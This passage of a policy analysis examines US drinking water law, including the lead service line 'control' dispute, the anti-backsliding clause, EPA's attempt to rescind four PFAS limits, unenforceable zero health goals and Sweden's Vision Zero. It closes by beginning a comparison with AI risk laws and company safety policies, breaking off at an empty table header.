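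The dispute over private property is about what "control" means. The Act defines a public water system to include pipes "under control of the operator". AWWA says this means pipes the system owns. Under EPA's rule, a system controls a pipe if it has the legal right and the physical ability to reach and replace it. The 1994 ruling didn't settle this, because the court objected only to the lack of notice.

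NRDC, which joined the case on EPA's side, points out that Congress wrote "owned" elsewhere in the Act and could have done so here. It adds that many cities once required lead service lines, as Chicago did until 1986, and that utilities often dictate the size, material and position of pipes they don't own. These are good arguments against equating control with ownership, but weaker ones for equating it with access, since a plumber with permission to enter a house has access to its pipes but doesn't control them. In a brief published by the California Attorney General (2026), a group of states supporting EPA argued more narrowly that EPA can require replacement on private property where state or local law gives the supplier control of the pipe for that purpose.

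In 1994 the judges deferred to EPA's reading of an unclear word. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts must decide for themselves which reading is best, so EPA now has less room for a generous definition.

The second Trump administration paused the case in February 2025 but decided that August to defend the rule (Willson, 2025, *EPA to defend Biden-era lead drinking water rule*). EPA's brief argues that replacing lead pipes is the only way to prevent harm "to the extent feasible", because the older approach, which the agency had used for more than thirty years, "failed to prevent system-wide lead contamination and widespread adverse health effects". This argument also follows from the wording of paragraph (b)(7), because once EPA finds that replacing the pipes is feasible and works better than corrosion control alone, it has little basis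 for requiring less.

EPA may still soften the rule in practice. In August 2026 it issued guidance on what counts as access and on how suppliers should list their pipes. It did so despite environmental groups' concerns, Willson (2026) reported in *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections*. EPA says the documents clarify existing requirements.

The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026), and does not appear to have ruled yet. NRDC's *What to Expect in Key EPA Cases on PFAS and Lead* predicts a decision six to twelve months after the argument, which would be between March and September 2027. If AWWA wins only on the meaning of "control", EPA will have to choose between leaving many shared pipes in the ground and letting suppliers replace only half of each, which can increase the lead in a family's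 water.

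## The ban on weakening standards and the attempt to withdraw PFAS limits

When EPA revises a drinking water standard, the Act requires the new standard to protect people at least as well as the old one. EPA has nevertheless been trying since May 2025 to remove its limits on four PFAS. It first asked the D.C. Circuit to strike them down, and when the court refused without a full hearing, EPA proposed to rescind them itself. That proposal was still not final on 21 November 2026 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*). The four limits therefore remain law, though suppliers don't have to meet them until 2029.

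### The anti-backsliding clause

Paragraph (b)(9) of the Act's standard-setting section requires EPA to review each standard at least every six years and revise it "as appropriate". Any revision "shall maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons". Congress added that requirement in 1996 and dropped an older one, which had obliged EPA to amend a standard whenever new technology allowed greater protection. The older text also required a review every three years, but it didn't expressly forbid a weaker standard.

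The clause lets EPA raise a limit only if people's health remains at least as well protected. If new research showed that a chemical was harmless at twice its current limit, EPA could argue that doubling the limit would maintain protection. It couldn't double the limit just because treatment had turned out to be expensive.

EPA might want to loosen its rules in three ways, and the law treats each differently.

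- **Raising a limit.** The clause applies directly. In *Arizona v. EPA* (2023), the D.C. Circuit wrote that revised regulations "may increase but not decrease health protections".
- **Withdrawing a decision to regulate.** The clause doesn't mention regulatory determinations, but under the perchlorate ruling, *NRDC v. Regan*, EPA can't take one back.
- **Delaying compliance.** The clause doesn't mention deadlines, and other parts of the Act allow extra time.

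### Four PFAS and the hazard index

The four chemicals are PFHxS, PFNA, GenX and PFBS. The 2024 rule set a limit of 10 ppt for each of the first three. PFBS has no limit of its own, but the rule restricts mixtures of two or more of the four through a formula called the hazard index.

The index assumes that small doses of different PFAS add up. As the National Law Review explains, a supplier divides the concentration of each chemical by a health-based benchmark and adds the results, and the total must not exceed 1. The benchmark is 10 ppt for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX, and 2,000 ppt for the much less toxic PFBS. Suppose a town's water averages 6 ppt of PFHxS, 5 ppt of PFNA, 5 ppt of GenX and 200 ppt of PFBS over a year:

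6/10 + 5/10 + 5/10 + 200/2,000 = 1.7

The water meets all three individual limits but exceeds the limit on mixtures. PFBS makes up more than 90% of the PFAS in this example but contributes only 0.1 to the index.

Rounding makes these limits looser than they look. EPA expressed the 10 ppt limits to one significant figure, so a supplier doesn't exceed the PFHxS limit until its average reaches 15 ppt. The index limit is rounded the same way and is exceeded only at 1.5 or above.

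Chemical manufacturers argue that the Act lets EPA regulate only individual contaminants. EPA's *Respondents' Final Brief* (2026) answers that the Act defines a contaminant as any "substance or matter in water", and that the agency has limited groups such as the trihalomethanes since 1979. The House committee also wrote in 1974 that EPA couldn't possibly regulate tens of thousands of chemicals one at a time. This is a convincing case that EPA can regulate a group, but the trihalomethane limit only adds up concentrations, so it is a weaker precedent for a formula that weights each chemical by its toxicity.

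The number of people the four limits would protect is uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Effort to Pull Back PFAS Limits Spurs Statutory Tug of War* (2025) describes a brief in which environmental groups cited a Biden-era EPA estimate that 18 million people drink water with harmful levels of the four chemicals. The manufacturers replied that, in other data, the chemicals were almost always below the levels EPA considered harmful.

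EPA's current proposal, *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026), estimates that only three water systems would have to act because of PFHxS alone. Another 212 would have to treat for it along with PFOA or PFOS, which usually occur in the same water. On this basis, EPA expects rescission to save $11.6 million a year and give up $6.7 million a year in health benefits.

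Those figures measure little of the harm the four chemicals do. EPA lacked the national data to include PFNA, GenX or PFBS in its main estimate. A rougher calculation suggests that dropping the limits on those chemicals and on the mixtures could save about $82 million a year, but EPA gives no matching estimate of the lost benefits. Even the $6.7 million reflects the extra PFOA and PFOS that plants treating for PFHxS would have removed, so it leaves out the effects of PFHxS itself.

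### From defending the limits to rescinding them

Two associations of water utilities challenged the 2024 rule in June of that year, as did manufacturers including Chemours. NRDC and other groups joined the case, *American Water Works Association v. EPA*, to defend the rule. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline covers the main steps since then, but it gives the date of the court's order as 12 January 2026, while the order itself is dated 21 January.

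| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | EPA defends the whole rule in court |
| 14 May 2025 | EPA announces that it will keep the PFOA and PFOS limits but rescind the others |
| 11 September 2025 | EPA asks the court to strike down the provisions on the four PFAS |
| 21 January 2026 | The court refuses |
| 19 March 2026 | The court refuses to separate the four PFAS from the rest of the case and put them on hold |
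| 18 May 2026 | EPA proposes to rescind the four limits and, separately, to allow more time for PFOA and PFOS |
| 18 September 2026 | The court hears oral argument on the whole rule |

In its January order, the D.C. Circuit (2026) wrote that the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action". The order left the dispute to the judges who would hear the full case and did not indicate which side was right. The court did not explain its March refusal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Motion to Sever Four PFAS Limits From Lawsuit* (2026).

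EPA's final brief, filed in March 2026, still contains its original defence of how it made the rule, even though the agency had disowned that defence six months earlier. The judges had told EPA to file a separate notice listing the parts it no longer supported.

The utilities have also narrowed their demands. In 2024 they wanted the court to strike down the entire rule. WaterWorld's *Water sector weighs in on legal challenge to EPA PFAS rule* (2026) reported that they now wanted the court to send the rule back to EPA without striking it down, to avoid disrupting work already under way. But in their reply brief, the two associations still ask the court to strike down the provisions on the four PFAS (AWWA and AMWA, 2026). The request to leave the rule in place presumably concerns PFOA and PFOS.

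### One round of public comment or two

For PFOA and PFOS, EPA invited comments on whether to regulate, made a final decision, then proposed limits and invited comments again. For the other four, it published preliminary determinations to regulate and proposed limits together in March 2023, allowed 60 days for comments on both, and made both final in April 2024.

Whether this was legal depends on one sentence of the Act. It gives EPA 24 months from "the determination to regulate" to propose a limit, and adds that EPA "may publish" the proposal "concurrent with the determination to regulate". In 2024 EPA read the second "determination to regulate" as the preliminary determination. EPA's *Respondents' Motion for Partial Vacatur* (2025) argues that both phrases mean the final determination, because the same words in the same sentence should have the same meaning. On that reading, EPA could propose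 a limit only on the day of the final determination or in the following 24 months, and the public would always get two rounds of comment.

In NRDC's *Respondent-Intervenors' Opposition to the Environmental Protection Agency's Motion for Partial Vacatur* (2025), the rule's defenders argue that the phrase covers the whole process from preliminary to final determination. They also note that Congress used "simultaneous" or "simultaneously" five times in the same section but "concurrent with" only here, which may suggest two processes running side by side.

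This reading is less strained than it sounds. For example, a deadline two years "after the trial" would run from the end of the trial, but a hearing "concurrent with the trial" could take place on any day of it. Still, "determination" more naturally means a decision than a process, which favours EPA's new reading.

The defence that EPA has abandoned is the better argument. Nothing else in the Act would stop the agency from publishing a proposal alongside a final determination, so it didn't need a clause permitting that. EPA now replies that the clause sets the earliest permissible date for a proposal, but "may" is a strange word for a prohibition.

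Past practice doesn't settle the matter, because EPA had never before issued a limit for a new contaminant through the 1996 selection process. In *EPA's Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS Could Slow Future Rulemakings*, Vargas (2026) points out that the new reading would require an extra round of comment and give opponents a second chance to sue. That is a considerable drawback for a process that produced no limits in its first 27 years.

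Even if EPA broke the rules, the mistake may not have mattered. In the 2003 *Waukesha* case, the D.C. Circuit asked whether the challengers would have submitted different comments that could have undermined the agency's reasoning. EPA says the public couldn't comment on the limits knowing that the agency would regulate PFBS only in mixtures. NRDC answers that dropping a separate determination for one chemical harmed nobody. The utilities' complaint is more concrete: they couldn't comment on how newer monitoring data affected the costs and benefits. If those data are as favourable as the manufacturers say, another round of comments might have changed the rule. EPA has given up its argument that the error was harmless, but NRDC maintains that the judges can still consider it.

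### Can EPA rescind a rule by calling it unlawful?

In its September 2025 motion, EPA acknowledged that it can't withdraw a determination because of new data, or revise a standard without maintaining protection. A court order would have avoided both obstacles. As MG+M The Law Firm explains, a rule that a court strikes down is legally treated as if it never existed, so the anti-backsliding clause has nothing to protect.

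In its May 2026 proposal, EPA argues that it can remove the limits without the court's help, because the clause covers only revisions of standards that EPA issued lawfully. It adds that the perchlorate ruling doesn't apply, because EPA had changed its view of the science in that case and is now correcting a legal error. The manufacturers had argued much the same in court, saying it would be extraordinary for Congress to bind EPA "to a rule that was invalid in the first place", as quoted by Bloomberg Law.

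That is sensible if the rule really is invalid, but EPA shouldn't have the last word on whether it is. A new administration can often find a legal flaw in a rule it dislikes, and EPA was still defending this procedure in December 2024. If the agency's change of mind were enough, the clause would protect a standard only as long as the government wanted to keep it. The D.C. Circuit can prevent this, because anyone harmed by a final rescission could challenge it there, and since *Loper Bright* the judges would decide for themselves what the disputed sentence means.

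EPA's fallback argument would weaken the clause more. The agency says that even if the clause applies, removing the limits would "maintain" protection, because no supplier has had to meet them yet and the public would be as protected as it is today. It relies on *Waukesha*, where the court accepted that a revised limit must maintain the protection that the existing one "actually provides". But the radium limits in that case had applied to suppliers for more than twenty years.

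If the argument succeeded, EPA could abolish any new limit during the three to five years before suppliers have to comply. For most new limits, at least one presidential election would fall within that period. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the September motion. EPA told the court then that the clause could restrict what it did next, even though no compliance deadline for the limits had passed at that point either.

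A similar question nearly arose in 2001, when EPA reconsidered its new arsenic limit more than four years before suppliers had to meet it. EPA kept the limit, so no court had to decide whether the clause already protected the limit.

Vargas identifies another weakness in the proposal. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the government had acted arbitrarily when it ended a whole immigration programme because of a legal problem with part of it, without considering whether to keep the rest. EPA says it proposed the PFAS limits too early, but that mistake doesn't obviously make its determinations to regulate unlawful. The agency could rescind the limits and keep the determinations.

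If the determinations survived, EPA would have to propose new limits, as it has had to do for perchlorate. If EPA withdrew them too, it could decide not to regulate the four chemicals at all. EPA is proposing to withdraw its findings on health and occurrence without claiming that they are wrong. It says that it hasn't reassessed them, and it refused to take comments on them.

NRDC expects this ruling, like the one on lead, between March and September 2027. If the judges accept the 2024 procedure, the proposed rescission loses its only stated basis. If they strike down both the limits and the determinations, EPA won't need the rescission. The ban on weakening standards will matter most if the judges find an error but leave the limits in place, or if EPA finishes the rescission before they rule.

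### Two more years for PFOA and PFOS

EPA is still defending the 4 ppt limits for PFOA and PFOS. It has separately proposed letting suppliers wait until 2031 to comply, through exemptions rather than by revising the standard. This makes the proposal harder to challenge under the anti-backsliding clause, which governs revisions.

Opponents could argue that an exemption open to every system over the limit is effectively a new deadline, and that two more years of exposure means less protection. But the Act expressly allows exemptions, so the clause can't forbid every delay. A better objection may be that Congress wanted regulators to consider each system's circumstances, while EPA would grant the extra time almost automatically.

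The two-year delay for PFOA and PFOS may do more harm than the rescission of limits on the other four chemicals. PFOA and PFOS accounted for more than 99% of the benefits that EPA could price in the 2024 rule. The comparison is incomplete, because EPA never priced the direct effects of the other four, and the rescission may be permanent while the delay ends on a fixed date. Still, a supplier could deliver contaminated water for two extra years while complying with the letter of the anti-backsliding clause.

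### What the clause protects

The clause constrains EPA. The utilities have attacked the 4 ppt limits as infeasible and too expensive, but EPA hasn't proposed raising them to 10 ppt. Without the clause, EPA could have argued for removing the other limits simply because they cost too much. Instead it has had to argue that they were void from the start, which is a narrower argument that a court can test against the text of the Act.

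A ban on weakening limits may also make an agency reluctant to set a strict one at first. Suppose EPA can't tell whether suppliers can reasonably afford to meet 5 ppb or only 10 ppb. If it chooses 10 and later learns that suppliers can afford 5, it can tighten the limit. If it chooses 5 and the costs are far higher than expected, it can't loosen the limit without showing that the new one protects people equally well. That is a reason to start at 10, but people will have less protection if EPA never tightens the limit, and its reviews have seldom led to tighter limits on chemicals.

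There is little direct evidence that the clause has had this effect. EPA knew about the clause when it chose 4 ppt for PFOA, the lowest level it considered feasible. The agency can also seek flexibility in other ways, such as long deadlines and generous rounding. Removing the clause would make strict first limits easier to adopt, but the next administration could also repeal them more easily, and suppliers might delay building treatment plants in the hope that it would.

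The Act protects a level of safety rather than a particular measure, which also makes sense for a law on catastrophic AI risk because safeguards go out of date. But while a water regulator can compare limits of 4 ppt and 10 ppt, a regulator that replaced one safeguard on AI models with another would find it much harder to prove that protection hadn't fallen. Legislators could at least avoid a dispute like the one over PFAS deadlines by stating that the ban on weakening standards applies from the day the regulator issues a rule.

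The clause also applies only to EPA's drinking water standards. In September 2026 the agency withdrew Biden-era guidance on preventing PFAS pollution of drinking water, according to *EPA Withdraws Guidance Preventing PFAS From Entering Drinking Water* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The agency didn't have to show that people would be equally well protected without the guidance. The clause doesn't require EPA or the states to inspect more suppliers or bring more enforcement cases, either.

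Litigation can weaken a standard while it remains law. Under the 2024 rule, suppliers must finish their first round of PFAS monitoring by 26 April 2027, which may well be before the court rules. A town designing a treatment plant now has to decide whether to pay to remove GenX and PFBS without knowing whether the law will require it.

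## What unenforceable zero goals do in practice

Chemical companies and their trade associations went to court over health goals of zero in 1987, 1992 and 2000, even though no water supplier can be fined for missing one. In the 2000 case, they continued after EPA told them that the enforceable limit would be the same whether they won or lost.

The record suggests that a zero goal has a large effect when EPA first sets a limit and very little afterwards. It has also given industry reason to worry about the cost of cleaning up polluted sites, though the link between the goal and those costs is weaker than the courts have implied. There is hardly any evidence that the public notices the goal.

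### Limits that stay where they are

When the goal is zero, EPA has to justify every part per billion it allows. The limit for para-dichlorobenzene, the mothball ingredient, went from a proposed 5 ppb to a final 75 ppb once EPA decided against a zero goal. The trihalomethane limit did not change when chloroform's goal later rose from zero to 70 ppb, but that limit never depended on chloroform alone.

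Later on, the goal has much less influence. Since 1996 EPA has tightened the numeric limits for only two existing chemical standards, trihalomethanes in 1998 and arsenic in 2001, and Congress had ordered both rules. No six-year review has led to a tighter limit for a chemical. EPA published full lists of goals and limits with its second review in 2010 and its fourth in 2024, and every chemical on the 2010 list has the same goal and limit on the 2024 list.

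| Review | Rules EPA chose to revise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2003 | Total coliform bacteria | Revised in 2013 |
| Second, 2010 | Acrylamide, epichlorohydrin, trichloroethylene (TCE), tetrachloroethylene (PCE) | EPA dropped the first two in 2017 and the others in 2024 |
| Third, 2017 | Eight rules on microbes and disinfection by-products | EPA was still working on a proposal in July 2024 |
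| Fourth, 2024 | None | |

By the fourth review, EPA had revised one of the 13 rules it had picked out. The 2013 revision replaced the limit on total coliforms, a broad group of mostly harmless bacteria, with a limit on *E. coli* and a duty to find and repair the defects that let bacteria in.

Technology doesn't explain why the limits haven't moved. In the fourth review, EPA looked at 22 contaminants whose limits it had set above their goals because laboratories couldn't then measure lower concentrations. Twenty of them are carcinogens with goals of zero. For 17 of the 22, newer data suggested that laboratories could now measure lower concentrations. EPA also reported that treatment equipment wasn't preventing any of the current chemical limits from being lower.

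Benzene is typical. Its limit is 5 ppb, and EPA thought laboratories might now be able to measure as little as 0.5 ppb. If the agency were regulating benzene for the first time, it would have to set the limit as close to zero as is feasible, possibly ten times lower than it is now. In a review, however, the Act requires EPA to revise a rule only "as appropriate", which EPA takes to mean when there is a meaningful opportunity to improve health, or to save money without reducing protection. Benzene averaged more than 0.5 ppb in 83 water systems serving about 320,000 people, or 0.16% of the systems with data. EPA decided that a revision wasn't worth the effort.

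That is a reasonable use of a small staff. But it means EPA sets the first limit based on its distance from zero, then decides whether to change it based on the expected benefit.

A zero goal has one procedural advantage. If a contaminant's limit equals its goal, EPA won't reconsider the limit while it is reassessing the health risk, because the goal might change. If the limit is above the goal only because laboratories can't reliably measure lower levels, EPA can meanwhile check whether their methods have improved. A zero goal also can't become too lax. In 2024 EPA found newer health assessments that might justify lowering 15 goals, all above zero. For cyanide, the evidence supported a goal of 4 ppb instead of the current 200 ppb.

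Zero goals can also outlast the evidence for them. In 2006 EPA concluded that the weedkiller alachlor was unlikely to cause cancer at low doses. EPA (2010) calculated that this could support a goal of 40 ppb, but the goal is still zero and the limit is still 2 ppb. By the reasoning of the chloroform ruling, EPA could hardly set a zero goal for alachlor in a new rule today, but the old goal remains because EPA hasn't issued a new rule.

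### Two solvents, from 2010 to 2024

TCE is a metal degreaser and PCE is the main dry-cleaning solvent. Both have a goal of zero and a limit of 5 ppb, which EPA chose because laboratories couldn't reliably measure less. Their history is the best test of whether a zero goal can lead EPA to lower an old limit.

The 2010 review found that a lower limit for PCE was probably feasible. About 96% of the 138,000 samples with usable data came from laboratories that reported results down to 0.5 ppb or lower. EPA's two listed treatments for PCE, carbon and blowing air through the water, could also reach 0.5 ppb. About 25 water systems averaged more than 5 ppb, while 412 to 519 systems, serving 12 to 15 million people, averaged more than 0.5 ppb.

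EPA had not finished its new assessment of how dangerous PCE was, so it couldn't say how many cancers a stricter limit would prevent, but it still put both solvents on the list for revision. It judged that a lower limit might do some good because the goal was zero, laboratories could now measure concentrations as low as a tenth of the limit, and millions of people were drinking water with concentrations between that level and the limit. In this case the zero goal helped justify revising the limits, as its defenders say it does.

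In 2011 EPA announced that it would cover the two solvents, TCE and PCE, in a single rule on carcinogenic volatile chemicals, along with six others that it already regulated. According to EPA's page on its third review, the solvents needed no detailed assessment because they were the subject of recent, ongoing or pending rulemaking. The group rule never appeared, and in 2024 EPA examined the solvents again and dropped them.

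By then it had its health assessments, and the risks turned out to be small.

| | TCE | PCE |
|---|---|---|
| People served by systems averaging above 0.5 ppb | 12.8 million | 15.8 million |
| Extra lifetime cancers per million people at 5 ppb | 10 | 0.3 |
| Extra lifetime cancers per million people at 0.5 ppb | 1 | 0.03 |
| EPA's ceiling on cases over 70 years | 120 | 5 |
| The same ceiling per year | 1.7 | 0.07 |

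Even the ceilings are probably too high. If all 12.8 million people drank water with the full 5 ppb of TCE, the calculation would be:

12.8 million × 10 per million = 128 cases over 70 years

That is close to EPA's figure, but nearly all of these people drink water with less TCE than that. EPA also cited its workload and the burden on states of adopting another rule.

On these numbers, EPA was plainly right to drop PCE, and dropping TCE was defensible. Its process is harder to defend, because it took 14 years to decide not to act, and for much of that time it didn't review the existing rule because it had promised a future one. The delay would have been just as long if the risks had turned out to be large.

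Acrylamide shows a different weakness. It gets into water as an impurity in polymers that water suppliers use to clump dirt together, and EPA limits how much the polymers may contain. In 2010 the agency found that manufacturers had reduced the impurity, with the median product at 0.006% acrylamide against a permitted 0.05%. EPA wanted to tighten the rule to keep that gain, and noted that the European Union allowed only a fifth as much acrylamide in treated water. In 2024 it gave the same improvement as a reason to leave the rule alone, because most products were already safer than the law required.

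Both arguments make some sense, but only the first keeps the worst manufacturer from getting worse. AI safeguards change much faster than water-treatment polymers, so a law that used the second argument to review its minimum standards could soon require less than most developers already do.

### Cleanup liability

Under the Superfund law of 1980, companies that own a polluted site or sent waste to it can be made to pay for cleaning it up. Amendments in 1986 require cleanups to at least attain the drinking water health goals where these are "relevant and appropriate under the circumstances". Polluters can therefore be required to meet health goals that water suppliers are not required to meet.

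This is how dry cleaners were able to sue over PCE in 1992. EPA argued that their trade association lacked standing, meaning it had no concrete injury that would entitle it to sue. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reasoning that some members already faced lawsuits over PCE contamination and that a lower goal would make cleanup more extensive and expensive.

But EPA's 1990 cleanup rules already made an exception for goals of zero. A cleanup generally has to meet any goal above zero, but where the goal is zero, it has to meet only the enforceable limit. Several states argued that this exception violated the 1986 amendments, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1993).

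EPA argued in its defence that nobody can show that water contains none of a substance, because a zero reading proves only that any amount present is too small for the instrument to detect. The judges agreed that a claim of zero contamination can be disproved but never proved. The states had suggested using the lowest detectable concentration in place of zero, and the court said EPA could do that but didn't have to.

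The cleanup rules set aside only goals of zero, the most demanding kind. Oddly, this can make cleanup standards stricter, relative to tap water limits, for chemicals not classed as carcinogens than for known carcinogens. Thallium, which EPA doesn't class as a carcinogen, has a goal of 0.5 ppb and a limit of 2 ppb, so a cleanup generally has to reach a level four times stricter than the tap water limit. Benzene is a known carcinogen with a goal of zero, so a cleanup generally only has to meet the ordinary limit of 5 ppb.

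The exception also weakens the reasoning in the dry cleaners' case, since PCE's goal was zero and the limit would normally have applied. EPA made this point against the chlorine industry in 2000. Williams answered that in 1990 EPA itself had refused to use the trihalomethane limit, then 100 ppb, as the cleanup level for chloroform at the Stringfellow hazardous waste site. That limit was a compromise between the dangers of by-products and the benefits of chlorination, which are irrelevant at a waste site. EPA instead chose 6 ppb, the concentration at which it calculated a cancer risk of one in a million.

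Polluters had reason to fear the assumption behind the zero goal, that any dose of chloroform carries some risk, because EPA also used it to arrive at 6 ppb. If the companies could overturn that assumption, EPA would lose its basis for both numbers. On that view, their lawsuit makes sense even if a zero goal never directly raised anyone's cleanup bill. The chance to overturn such an assumption also gives industry a reason to contest zero goals that have no effect on tap water.

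### What customers learn from the annual report

Since the late 1990s, community water systems have had to give customers an annual water quality report, known as a consumer confidence report. It lists each regulated contaminant the supplier detected, with the level found, the enforceable limit and the health goal. A customer whose water has 2 ppb of TCE will see a limit of 5 ppb, a goal of zero and no violation.

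Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied the effect of introducing these reports, using data from 517 community water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could publicise it less directly, so the researchers could compare the change in violations between the two groups. The utilities that had to mail their reports cut total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

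One state may not be typical, and large utilities differ from small ones in many ways besides how they must deliver their reports. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis with national data from 1990 to 2001. They matched similar systems and compared how their health violations changed. Violations again fell significantly, although Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of their further results were less robust than the result for the basic duty to disclose.

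Both studies count violations of enforceable rules. A supplier can't violate a health goal, so neither study can show whether printing a goal of zero in the next column made any difference. A utility manager who dreads telling customers about a violation may not be embarrassed to report 2 ppb of TCE, which is within the limit. To find out whether the goal matters, researchers would have to check whether contaminant levels fell among suppliers already below the limit.

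In several survey experiments in New Jersey, described in *Public Reactions to Annual Reports on Drinking Water Quality*, Johnson (2003) found that customers soon forgot the reports they received, and that reading one hardly changed their opinion of their water. They reacted no differently to invented reports that showed a violation than to reports that didn't. If customers don't react to a broken limit, they probably won't react to an unmet goal either. The fall in violations may therefore owe more to managers' fear of customers than to anything customers did.

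People can understand a benchmark when they have a reason to look at it. *Public Views on Drinking Water Standards as Risk Indicators* (Johnson, 2008) surveyed New Jersey households with private wells, who have to decide whether to treat their water. Most trusted the standard and could compare their own result with it.

Zero goals don't seem to have discouraged people from drinking tap water either. ASDWA's *Two Recently Released National Surveys Measure American Perception and Concern* (2020) reports an American Water Works Association poll in which 77% of utility customers rated their water excellent or good. They seemed to judge it by taste, look and smell, which wouldn't reveal a trace of arsenic.

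### California's numbers above zero

California publishes its own public health goals, which don't bind suppliers either. For a carcinogen, the state normally sets the goal at the concentration with a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk, instead of at zero. Its goals are 0.004 ppb for arsenic and 0.007 ppt for PFOA. No supplier could meet either goal, just as none could meet zero, but the state's goals vary with how dangerous it thinks each chemical is.

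Nonzero goals can also reveal a disagreement about relative risk that the federal goals for TCE and PCE hide, because both are zero. California's goals are 1.7 ppb for TCE, set in 2009, and 0.06 ppb for PCE, set in 2001, which imply that PCE is much more dangerous. EPA's 2024 figures reverse the order, with TCE over 30 times as risky as PCE at the same concentration. This is probably partly because California's PCE goal is older than EPA's assessment.

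California also requires a supplier with more than 10,000 connections to report, every three years, each contaminant that exceeded the state's public health goal. The report must state the health risk and estimate the cost of getting closer to the goal, and the supplier must hold a public hearing. The supplier doesn't have to install anything, but it must at least work out what reducing the remaining risk would cost, which federal law doesn't require of a supplier that meets the limit.

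### Duty, aspiration and symbolism

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller distinguished a morality of duty from a morality of aspiration. Duty sets the minimum that people may demand of one another, and they can fairly blame someone who falls short. Aspiration concerns excellence, which we may admire, but we shouldn't punish people for ordinary failures to reach it. Fuller also thought that a law demanding the impossible fails as law.

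The two numbers in the Safe Drinking Water Act and the Ohio case both fit Fuller's distinction well. In the Ohio case, Congress had turned an aspiration into a duty for polluters, and EPA turned it back into an aspiration where nobody could prove compliance. The fit is weaker in one respect, because Fuller's aspirations belong to someone who is trying to live up to them, while the Act gives a supplier already under the limit, at 4 ppb of benzene, no reason to try for 3. Only EPA has to consider the goal, mainly when it sets the limit.

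EPA's attitude therefore matters. In *Implementing Federal Environmental Policies: The Limits of Aspirational Commands* (1978), the law professors James Henderson and Richard Pearson warned that an order to strive for something works poorly on an official who doesn't share the aim, because a court can't easily distinguish real effort from token effort. The duty to review each standard and revise it "as appropriate" is an example. EPA has completed four reviews, with detailed data and long explanations, and has tightened no chemical limit as a result. It may have been right nearly every time, but a judge would struggle to show it if EPA had been wrong. The duty to set a new limit as close to the goal as is feasible leaves less room for token effort, since challengers can test EPA's choice against laboratory data and treatment records.

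In *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), John Dwyer argued more harshly that legislators win credit by promising safety regardless of cost, and leave an agency with a law it can't sensibly carry out. The agency then protects itself by doing very little. His main example was the Clean Air Act's programme for hazardous air pollutants, which required an ample margin of safety even for carcinogens with no known safe dose. Applied literally, that requirement could have closed whole industries. EPA regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants in twenty years.

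Drinking water is useful evidence because the same agency faced the same scientific problem in the same period. EPA could set a goal of zero without setting the limit at zero, and it began regulating about 60 contaminants between 1987 and 1992. Congress had imposed deadlines, which must account for much of the difference. Still, zero goals clearly didn't stop the agency from regulating, and Dwyer's argument seems to apply only to zeros that are binding. EPA has regulated few new contaminants since 1996, but the missing data and the new economic tests explain that better than the goals do.

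In *When Is a Goal Rational?* (2005), the philosophers Karin Edvardsson Björnberg and Sven Ove Hansson argue that the purpose of a goal is to guide and motivate action towards it. A good goal is therefore precise, lets people check their progress, can at least be approached, and makes people want to approach it. A goal can meet these criteria even if no one ever reaches it.

The goal of zero benzene does well on most of these criteria. It is precise, suppliers can get closer to it, and a laboratory can measure how far away they are, though it could never confirm that they had reached zero. The goal is weakest at motivating suppliers, because EPA doesn't reward them for doing better than the limit, their customers rarely notice, and EPA seldom tightens the limit.

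### Vision Zero on the roads

In 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted a comparable goal for road traffic, called Vision Zero, that eventually nobody would be killed or seriously injured on the country's roads. The policy also shifted much of the responsibility from drivers to the people who design roads and vehicles, on the grounds that drivers will make mistakes and designers should make sure those mistakes don't kill anyone.

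Some of the measures worked well. Sweden rebuilt many of its busier rural roads with three lanes, the middle one alternating between directions, and a steel cable barrier to prevent head-on crashes. Evaluations by the Swedish road research institute VTI found that deaths on these roads fell by about three-quarters.

It is much harder to say what the goal itself achieved. In Sweden 541 people died on the roads in 1997 and 229 in 2023, a fall of 58%. In Great Britain, which had no comparable national goal for most of that period, deaths fell from 3,599 to 1,624, or 55%. Cars and emergency medicine improved in both countries. Sweden's roads were already among the safest in the world in 1997, which may have made further progress harder, so the comparison could understate the policy's effect. Still, it doesn't show that declaring a goal of zero cut deaths by more than half.

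Sweden also set interim targets. The first was to halve deaths by 2007, to about 270, but Sweden missed it badly and very publicly, with 471 deaths. The government then aimed for no more than 220 deaths in 2020, and the count that year was 204, though the pandemic had reduced traffic. Critics can hold a government to an interim target because it can be missed on a known date. The Safe Drinking Water Act has no interim targets, so nobody can say whether benzene in American tap water is ahead of schedule or behind.

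Los Angeles borrowed the slogan in 2015 and promised to end traffic deaths by 2025. Fewer than 200 people died on its streets in 2015, and more than 300 died in 2022.

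## Goals and practicable duties in current AI laws and company policies

No AI law in force in December 2026 sets both a goal of zero catastrophic risk and a separate duty to get as close to zero as feasible. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but it does so in rules for uses such as hiring and exam marking. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

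The table below compares these laws with the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop Claude and ChatGPT, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026. The last two entries date from November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive outlines legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and British prime minister Andy Burnham calls for human control of AI in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

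| Instrument | Goal for the risk | Duty | Who judges what is practicable or acceptable | If the duty is met but the risk stays high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
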